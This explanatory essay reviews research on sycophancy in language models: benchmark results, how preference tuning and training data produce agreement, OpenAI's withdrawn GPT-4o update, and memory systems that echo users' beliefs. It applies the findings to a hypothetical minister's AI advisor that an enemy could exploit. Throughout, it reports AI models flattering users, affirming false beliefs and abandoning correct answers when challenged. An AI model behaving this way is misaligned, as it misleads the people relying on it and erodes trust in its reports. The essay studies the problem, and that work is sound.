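The most widely quoted result on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*), which reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Read literally, this is a relative increase, so if people endorsed an action 39 percent of the time, the models would endorse it 58 percent of the time.

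The paper's own chart suggests that the figure of 49 is instead a difference in percentage points. The chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which was 39 percent for general requests for advice and zero for the Reddit posts. A percentage increase cannot be calculated from a rate of zero. The models averaged 48 points above the human rate on general advice and 51 points above it on Reddit. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the study, applies the figure of 49 to these two sets together, and weighting 48 and 51 by the number of prompts in each set gives 49.2. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the chart in points, with models ranging from 38 to 55 points above the human rate on general advice.

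On this reading, the models endorsed the user in about 87 percent of the general advice cases that counted, more than twice the human rate of 39 percent, which is a more striking result than the headline. The human rate of zero for the Reddit posts is less informative, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

The "cases that counted" were only answers that explicitly endorsed or explicitly declined to endorse what the user had done, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title. The rate leaves out neutral answers and those that simply helped, because human annotators could not reliably tell these two apart. For a typical model, this left only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. When the researchers counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers, most models still endorsed users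 much more than people did, except Qwen and Mistral-7B.

The audit is also getting old. Cheng and colleagues ran it between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Models in 2026

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) provides the best comparison of newer models. Its August 2026 results cover 18 models and 349 claims, including contested ones such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed. For each claim, the researchers had AI systems write 32 prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced, and screened out any that introduced new evidence. AI judges then estimated how probable the claim seemed to the user and how probable the model's answer made it sound.

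The Pander Score measures how far the answers follow the users' beliefs, on the scale of log odds. At a score of 0 the answer doesn't depend on the user's belief, and at 20 it moves about a fifth as far as the belief does. The last two columns of the table below apply the scores to a claim that a model would put at 50 percent for a neutral user. They show what its answer would be, on average, for a user who sounds 80 percent sure, like the minister.

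| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction | 50% becomes, in conversation | 50% becomes, under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 50% | 57% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 52% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 55% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 56% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 60% | 73% |

The difference between conversation and instruction is probably the most important result here for governments. In conversation, the user asks about a claim, while under instruction the user assumes it is true and sets a task, like a doctor who asks for a report recommending discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". Botas and colleagues kept only instructions where the truth of the assumption clearly mattered. All 18 models deferred more under instruction than in conversation, including Claude Fable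 5, which had shown almost no deference in conversation.

A minister's staff are at least as likely to ask a model for a plan to reinforce the north as to ask whether the attack will come there. A model that would have questioned the belief that the attack will come in the north in conversation may write the plan without comment. It can avoid this without refusing the task. In one example, a user asked for signs with an exaggerated health claim, and Claude Fable 5 wrote them with the number corrected.

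Some leading models now show very little sycophancy in plain conversation about factual claims. Under instruction, the results are mixed. Grok 4.6 scored 34, while Grok-4-1-fast, an older and faster model from the same company, scored 84. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Claude Fable 5, had the lowest score of all 18 models, at 12. The models in these pairs differ in more than age, so neither pair establishes a trend. There is no comparable evidence that social sycophancy has fallen, and the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested for it in 2026 still had high scores.

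A good score for one model is also weak evidence about other models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 5, which comes from the same developer as Claude Fable 5, adopted users' suggestions 78 percent of the time in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

The ranking in the table is more reliable than the numbers. It barely changed when Botas and colleagues used different judges, but one of their two judges, working alone, gave every model an instruction score 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. The test also covers only single exchanges in English. A low score isn't always good, because a model that couldn't learn anything from anyone would score zero. Scores may also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares ELEPHANT scores from chat interfaces with scores from the programming interfaces that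 researchers generally use. A ministry that has built its own platform would need to test that platform.

### Questions without an answer key

Most of these tests use questions about facts with known answers or about personal conduct, whereas the minister wants a judgement about what an enemy will do next month, on which competent analysts may disagree.

The same amount of deference can do more harm simply because a model is less certain. Yao and colleagues separate the "push" that a suggestion gives a model from the "gap" between the model's own answer and the suggested one. The suggestion can change the answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose the minister's opinion always multiplies an advisor's odds on the north by 4. If the advisor starts at 9 to 1 for the south, it ends at 9 to 4 and still recommends preparing for a southern attack. If it starts at 3 to 1, it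 ends at 3 to 4 and recommends preparing for a northern one. The minister has influenced it equally in both cases, but a test that counts changed answers would detect only the second. A model that rarely abandons facts it knows well may therefore defer much more often on a forecast.

The missing answer key is also a problem for the definition, because S covers only false stances and nobody can say whether the minister's stance is false until the attack comes. ELEPHANT partly solves this by telling the same quarrel from each party's side. According to *When the market asks no price*, models affirmed both sides in 48 percent of cases. A tester could do the same with the minister's file by opening two conversations, one in which the minister expects an attack in the north and one in which he expects it in the south. If the advisor endorses both, it is following the minister, and the tester can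 establish that without knowing where the enemy will attack.

What a minister knows is harder to account for. Botas and colleagues removed new evidence from their prompts, and Atwell and colleagues compared the user with a random first name. Both choices make sense for measuring sycophancy in general, but they don't show how much an advisor should defer to someone who reads secret reports every morning. To find out, a ministry would need a record of what its ministers expected in the past and how often they were right.

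## How training makes models agree with their users

A model's readiness to agree with its user comes from its training, and developers mostly did not intend it. The usual explanation is that people like answers that agree with them, so preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers people like, teaches it to agree. Parts of this explanation have good evidence behind them, including a theorem about how tuning can magnify a small preference for agreement. But in 2026, researchers who tested open models at every stage of training found that most of the sycophancy was there before preference tuning began.

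### What raters prefer

Developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a model produces during preference tuning, so they usually have raters compare a limited number of answer pairs and train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model gives any answer a score, called its reward, and tuning makes high-reward answers more likely. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher.

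Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

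The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison was uneven because only the agreeing answer gave reasons. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also generally preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters could not look anything up, so they were in roughly the same position as someone judging an intelligence assessment before an attack.

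A general preference for agreeable answers isn't necessarily harmful, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether raters also favour agreement when the user is wrong. An AI grader scored the answers in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

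When users made valid factual claims, raters in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by over 14 points, which is harmless. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The taste for flattery therefore varies between groups of people, and what a reward model learns depends heavily on whom the developers ask.

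*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias is strongest when raters judge answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will take the agreeing answer for the correct one. The Chatbot Arena figure of 23.4 points fits this conjecture, but the larger overall gap in Anthropic's data fits it less well. If the conjecture is right, a ministry would take a risk by tuning an advisory model on its own staff's ratings, because staff who already expect an attack in the north would rate "north" as a good answer.

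Some developers use AI judges instead of human raters, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a judge whose written criteria stressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

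### How tuning multiplies agreement

A slight preference among raters can have a larger effect on the finished model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves when this happens, for an idealised form of preference tuning. The tuning looks for the mix of answers with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the strength of the optimisation, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. The best mix then has a simple form, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

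new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The theorem follows from this. Tuning changes the average level of agreement by

covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

where both quantities describe answers from the starting model. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have the larger weights. So tuning makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, averaged over prompts in which the user is wrong, agreeing answers tend to earn the larger weights.

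If every answer either agrees with the user or corrects the user, the result comes down to a multiplication of odds, just like Bayes' rule:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

Suppose the minister wrongly expects an attack in the north, and the starting model would agree with probability 0.4. Agreeing answers earn a reward of 1, corrections earn 0.5, and β is 2. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 for agreement and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for correction, so their ratio is about 2.72. Multiplying the starting odds of agreement, 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67, by this ratio gives new odds of about 1.81. This raises the probability of agreement to about 0.64, making it more likely than correction.

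Raters don't have to be very biased for training to make a model agree with its users. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time, its reward is about 0.5 higher.

If the starting model has learned the correct answer and would agree with probability only 0.02, the same ratio multiplies odds of 1 to 49, and the probability of agreeing rises to only about 0.05. With identical rewards, agreement rises by 24 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second. According to the paper, the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in what it has learned, whatever the user thinks. With a ratio of 2.72, the largest possible rise is from about 38 to 62 percent, which occurs when the model starts out fairly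 evenly divided.

The paper does not discuss deception, but its formula suggests that a trained preference for agreement could help a deceiver. The preference has the most effect when the model is unsure. Dummy tanks and a double agent's report may fail to convince an advisor that the attack will come in the north and still leave it unsure. The false evidence might therefore not have to outweigh the rest of the advisor's file, as long as it leaves the question close enough for the minister's stated opinion to decide the answer. This is an inference from an idealised formula, and it only holds if tuning has taught the model to favour agreement on questions like the minister's.

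There is some experimental support for this. Yao and colleagues compared questions that a model was more and less sure about, and found that the push from a user saying "I think the answer is X" differed by a factor of two or three at most. The opinion therefore changed far more answers where the model was unsure. But these were exam questions, and nobody had planted false evidence to create the uncertainty.

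Stronger optimisation can reduce agreement, because the exponential weight favours rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose that agreeing answers always earn 1, while corrections earn 0 in 95 percent of cases and 3 in the other 5 percent. If the model starts at 40 percent agreement, tuning at strength β = 1 raises agreement to 48 percent, but tuning at β = 2 cuts it to 19 percent.

Such effects may be one reason Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. They had a model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise arguments that the user liked.

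### How often rewards favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also tests how often real reward models meet the condition. The researchers took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, half with instructions to agree with the user and half with instructions to correct the user, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

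On the remaining 60 to 70 percent, the reward models scored the correcting answers higher. The share may be somewhat too high or too low, since the two sets of answers came from different instructions and may have differed in tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging style would favour the agreeing answers even if agreement itself had no effect on its scores. The reward models were also small. The largest had about 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers often use much bigger ones.

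A second test used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from a different language model. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is partly true by construction, because picking high-scoring answers yields more of whatever scores highly. More usefully, scores for one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

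### Most of it was there before preference tuning

If preference tuning were the main source of sycophancy, a model should be much less sycophantic just before that stage. Checking this requires saved copies of the model from each stage of training, called checkpoints, which few developers release. Yang and colleagues found three model families that had them. The table gives their scores at each stage on the tests of pushback, shared opinions and social sycophancy. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

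| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
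| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four were in OLMo 3. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average score across all nine rows rose by only 0.3 points.

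The largest late increase came after preference tuning, when OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 in a final stage that rewards the model for answers a program can check. There is no obvious reason this would teach a model to share its users' opinions, so training may also cause sycophancy in ways nobody has identified.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. In each model they found a pattern of internal activity associated with siding with the user, and they measured how strongly different training examples produced it. Supervised fine-tuning examples and preference examples produced it about equally on average, but fine-tuning used far more examples, about 7 times as many for Tülu 3, 17 times for OLMo 3 and 43 times for SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all fine-tuning datasets. They tended to contain subjective,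 cheerful text with words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may have picked up warmth as well as sycophancy.

This analysis also provided some evidence for the usual explanation. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected answers did.

Frontier models that had already been through preference tuning wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. If that tuning had made them sycophantic, a small model could become sycophantic by imitating them during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

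### When the preference data contains no flattery

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference tuning in OLMo 3, one of the same models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues had seen a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval.

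The fine-tuned model already scored 60.5 on SycEval, which limited how far its score could rise. That limit is not enough to explain the difference between the experiments, because the odds of giving way rose by only about 15 percent on SycEval but more than tripled in the other experiment. The tests also differ in that SycEval's rebuttals go on to supply arguments and citations, while the other experiment's objections were only one or two sentences long. Preference tuning may have weakened the model's resistance to brief objections in particular.

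The way developers made OLMo 3's preference data explains much of the rise. For about half of the pairs, they took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. They did this because the large model's answers are generally better, but it also gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave way 35 percent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the resulting model gave way 0.6 percent of the time.

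The model learned to give way to users, which someone reading its training data would not have predicted. About 6 percent of the preferred answers agreed with a stance of the user's, as did about 6 percent of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time, so the data mostly favoured correcting the user. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't help.

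Preference tuning can make a model much more sycophantic even if no rater likes flattery, but it can also reduce sycophancy. Tülu 3's developers drew pairs of answers from a larger pool of models and had an AI judge choose between the answers. Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after preference tuning than before it.

### Two behaviours with different origins

Some of the disagreement goes away if sycophancy is more than one behaviour. In their October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. They first put a claim in the prompt next to the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pre-trained model already moved towards the claim, and did so more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons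 between two kinds of statement, the same one had the larger effect on both the pre-trained model and the finished model trained from it.

They also let the model answer first and then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pre-trained models largely kept their answers. Every later checkpoint, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, gave up correct answers more often than the pre-trained model it came from. Preference tuning then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

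Both behaviours could affect the minister. An opinion sent with the intelligence file is a claim in the prompt, and models defer to such claims from pre-training onwards. If the advisor answers "south" and the minister objects, the advisor's response depends much more on how the developer trained it after pre-training.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pre-trained models gave way to misleading cues much less than finished models did, and concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that this susceptibility comes largely from later training. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding on objections, but not with their finding on claims in the prompt. Comparing pre-trained and finished models can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning, so it does not show that preferences are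 the cause.

### Does the theorem conflict with these results?

The theorem describes how tuning changes a model that already agrees with its users with some probability, and the proof holds wherever that probability came from. If a fine-tuned model already agrees 92 percent of the time, the ratio in the minister's example would raise this only to 97 percent. And if rewards favour correction on most prompts, as they did in the tests with public reward models, tuning should reduce agreement on many of them. A mixture of small rises and falls is therefore roughly what the theorem predicts.

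Blank and colleagues' result also fits the theorem. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. When one teacher model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones, the method works roughly as if it rewarded an answer for being more probable under the first teacher than under the second. When a user objects, giving way is far more probable under the large teacher, whose answers are preferred, so it earns the higher reward.

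Yang and colleagues' results do count against a broader claim in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that preference data is the root cause of sycophancy. In the three model families they tested, most of the sycophancy came from something other than preference data, unless the frontier models that wrote the fine-tuning data had passed it on.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to the models a government is likely to use. The stage-by-stage results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues also tested models with up to 72 billion and found that claims in the prompt influenced them in much the same way, but they had only the pre-trained and finished versions of these larger models. Frontier developers keep their checkpoints and much of their training recipes secret.

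Later training can clearly remove a lot of sycophancy, wherever it began. Claude Fable 5's Pander Score of 1 in conversation would be hard to explain otherwise. The small models are therefore reasonable evidence of where sycophancy can start, but weak evidence of how much sycophancy preference tuning adds or removes in a frontier model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a large commercial model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed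 the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

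The theorem would predict this if the new mix of rewards favoured agreement more than the old one did. It also shows that the reward signal can restrain sycophancy in a commercial model as well as increase it. However, the account is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, written within a week, and it gives no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Those included changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse.

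OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because the users approved. Their approval was poor evidence, since people who enjoy agreement will approve of a model that agrees with them more.

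## The argument that deceiving the leader is enough

If an advisor repeats whatever the leader believes, a deceiver who has fooled the leader may be able to leave the advisor alone. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The deceiver can learn what the leader believes and keep the leader believing it.
2. The belief reaches the advisor, either in the prompt itself or in something the system adds to it.
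3. The advisor affirms the belief even when the evidence it holds points the other way.
4. The leader or the leader's staff count the affirmation as support for the belief.

If all four premises hold, the minister's enemy can ignore the language model. But each premise will hold in some cases and fail in others. If each held 80 percent of the time, given that the ones before it did, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time.

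Suppose the minister reads the advisor's "north" and stays 80 percent confident. The fourth premise is then false, but the enemy is no worse off, because the advisor still hasn't warned anyone. So the first three premises are enough to show that the advisor won't hinder the deception. The argument needs the fourth only to reach the stronger conclusion that the advisor makes the deception work better than it would have without an AI.

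### Who has argued parts of it

Military writers have already argued that AI advisors agree too readily and that officers will trust them too much. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) argues that sycophantic AI harms a military in the short term by worsening its users' cognitive biases, and in the long term by leading the organisation to overtrust it. The Asser Institute, the Dutch research institute where Kwik works, gives the example of an AI that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

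PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, made a similar case in June 2026. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" to command decisions. It warned that AI could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives.

In both accounts, the military harms itself. Neither Kwik's abstract nor Liu's list of dangers mentions an enemy who exploits the effect.

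Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, does consider an enemy. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* argues that AI planning tools led the United States and Israel to underestimate how far Iran would escalate in their 2026 war, including by closing the Strait of Hormuz. An adversary who knows that India relies on such tools could surprise it by doing what the tools rate as improbable. This is close to the part of Magruder's principle that recommends attacking where the opponent isn't looking, but Srivatsan's adversary does nothing to keep India's attention elsewhere.

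It is also hard to tell how much of Srivatsan's example is sycophancy. According to the article, the tools had learned from Iran's earlier behaviour and also followed commanders' preferences. A model that had learned from years of Iranian restraint might predict restraint even when the commander expected the opposite.

Other deceivers target the machine directly. War on the Rocks (2026) describes Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and the opposing side lost about half its force. Such decoys mislead the advisor, but they cost money to build. The cheaper method, in which an enemy reinforces only the leader's existing belief and the advisor repeats it, is an inference from Magruder's principle and sycophancy. No published experiment appears to have tested this method from start to finish.

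### A channel the deceiver never touched

Another maxim in the CIA's 1980 paper, Jones's Lemma, helps explain why an echo would be so useful. It is named after R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. According to the lemma, deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but, up to a point, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception. Jones gave the example of telephone hoaxes, which are easy because the hoaxer has to fake only a voice and the victim can't check it against a face.

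An advisor gives a minister a new channel of information, which should make the enemy's task harder, only if it does more than echo what the minister already believes. Suppose the minister's odds on an attack in the north are 4 to 1, but the attack is coming in the south. If an independent advisor names the right region three times in four, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of whichever region it names. Three times in four it says south, and the minister's odds on the north fall to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. An advisor that only echoes the minister says north every time, and if the minister takes it for an independent advisor, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92 percent.

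The enemy would normally need a double agent to get that result. A sycophantic advisor works like one, but the enemy doesn't have to recruit it, feed it documents or even know it exists.

The comparison with a double agent is limited, though, because a double agent can tell the victim something new, such as that an army is gathering in south-east England. An echoing advisor can only repeat what the leader already believes, perhaps with better arguments, so it is no use to a deceiver who needs to plant a belief.

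The advisor's agreement can even hinder a deceiver who wants to change the minister's mind. Suppose the minister correctly expects an attack in the north, and the enemy wants the minister to expect it in the south. The advisor will keep affirming the minister's correct belief, so the enemy has to overcome both the belief and the advisor's support for it. If the comparison is right, sycophancy makes existing beliefs easier to maintain and harder to change, so it would widen the difference in difficulty that Magruder's principle describes.

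### What the deceiver can see

The first premise assumes that the deceiver knows what the leader believes. According to another of the CIA paper's maxims, accurate feedback about how the victim is reacting improves a deception's chance of success. The Allies had exceptionally good feedback from German signals in 1944, but even these did not show why German troops stayed in Norway.

Most deceivers see much less. They may have the leader's speeches, satellite pictures of the brigades' positions, some leaks and perhaps a spy, all of which can mislead. Brigades in the north may mean that the minister expects an attack there, or only that the army built its barracks there. The minister may say "north" in public to hide a growing suspicion of the south.

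Some beliefs are easy to guess without spies, because they follow from geography or published doctrine. Anyone with a map could see why the Germans might expect an invasion at Calais. It is harder to notice when such a belief starts to weaken.

A deceiver who relies on an advisor echoing the leader needs to notice quickly when the leader's beliefs change. If the minister has privately begun to suspect an attack from the south and mentions it to the advisor, a sycophantic advisor will encourage the suspicion. The enemy, unaware of this, may still be putting dummy tanks on the northern border. An advisor that formed its own view of the file might have believed the tanks were real. So an echoing advisor saves the deceiver the work of fooling it, but makes the deceiver depend more on good information about the leader.

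The advisor could itself be a source of that information. Stored conversations would show what the minister expects, how confidently, and which reports have caused doubt. An enemy who could read them would have something like the insight the Allies had into German thinking in 1944. The enemy would have to break into the system but would not need to alter anything in it.

### How the belief reaches the advisor

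The minister can most easily convey a belief to the advisor by typing it. The timing and wording make some difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models agreed more often with users who stated their view at the start than with users who objected afterwards. Models also agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person ("I believe") than in the third.

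Staff often write the prompt, and an aide who types "the minister expects the north" is reporting someone else's belief. That may weaken the model's tendency to affirm the belief but won't necessarily remove it, since GPT-4o-mini also deferred to a stranger's opinion in Atwell and colleagues' experiment.

A belief can also reach the advisor through a long conversation in which nobody states it as a belief. Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students each use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries per student. The researchers then gave five models new requests for personal advice taken from Reddit, with and without a student's history, and checked whether the models found any fault with the person asking. In another condition, they replaced the history with a memory profile, a short summary of what the conversation revealed about the student.

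Memory profiles raised this kind of agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, although the full conversations raised its agreement by 25 percent. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

Some of the effect had nothing to do with the users' views. When the researchers supplied an artificial conversation not taken from any student, Llama 4 Scout still became 15 percent more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 percent. This is a reason to vary only the user's views when testing for an echo. A tester who compares the minister's long conversation with an empty one will count the effect of length as an effect of belief.

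The same study has more direct evidence on whether a model can infer a user's views. Two of the models wrote explanations of political topics, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own politics. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. A minister who has spent two weeks asking about northern roads and fuel depots might similarly reveal an expectation about where an enemy will attack, though that is narrower than a political outlook.

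### What the system remembers

Many chatbots now save statements by their users that seem worth keeping, and add some or all of them to the prompts of later conversations. Suppose the minister tells a chatbot on Monday that the attack will come in the north. On Friday, someone using the same account asks where it will come. Although the question doesn't reveal the minister's belief, the system adds a note to the prompt that the user expects the attack in the north.

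Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual questions in *MemSyco-Bench*. For example, a user might mention learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later ask whether it is. Without any memory, 18.7 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers matched the mistaken belief, presumably through ignorance. With each of seven memory systems, the share rose to between 32 and 43 percent, so echo accounts for the additional 13 to 24 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the share rose from 27 percent to between 44 and 65 percent.

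A memory system can also drop the advisor's side of an argument. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant, then asked models a question that the misconception would lead them to answer wrongly. They counted how often a model that answered correctly on its own switched to the user's error. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, first with the whole conversation in the prompt and then with only the notes that each of three commercial memory systems made from it.

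| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step in which the system makes its notes, because it saves what the user said but loses the correction. With Mem0, the error rate on the moral questions was 43.7 percent when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1 percent when it had criticised it, but only 6.9 percent when the user had accepted the criticism. An advisor that argued well for the south on Monday might therefore have only a note on Friday that the minister expects the north, unless the minister had conceded the point.

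The minister's question probably falls between the two columns. Like the science questions, it has a right answer, but the model can't have learned that answer in training. The moral questions may exaggerate the danger, because a model could read a note about a user's principles as guidance on what the user wants. That reading is less natural for a note about where brigades will go.

Xiang and colleagues found less difference between notes and whole conversations. With the full dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose to 32.7 percent, about as high as with the better memory systems. The two studies may differ because many of Bensal and colleagues' conversations included an assistant's correction, which a model given the whole text could still read.

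*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming numbers. It gave 18 models stored notes about a user, then a neutral question whose answer should not have depended on the user's beliefs. The median model failed on about 97 percent of the items, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59 percent.

However, the researchers had searched for notes and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also gave each model three attempts at every item and counted the item as failed if any answer was bad. Under that rule, a 59 percent failure rate means between 26 and 59 percent of GPT-5.2's individual answers were bad, depending on whether the failures were spread across many items or concentrated in a few. The experiment is good evidence that a stored belief can influence the answer to a neutral question in every model tested, but only weak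 evidence of how often this happens.

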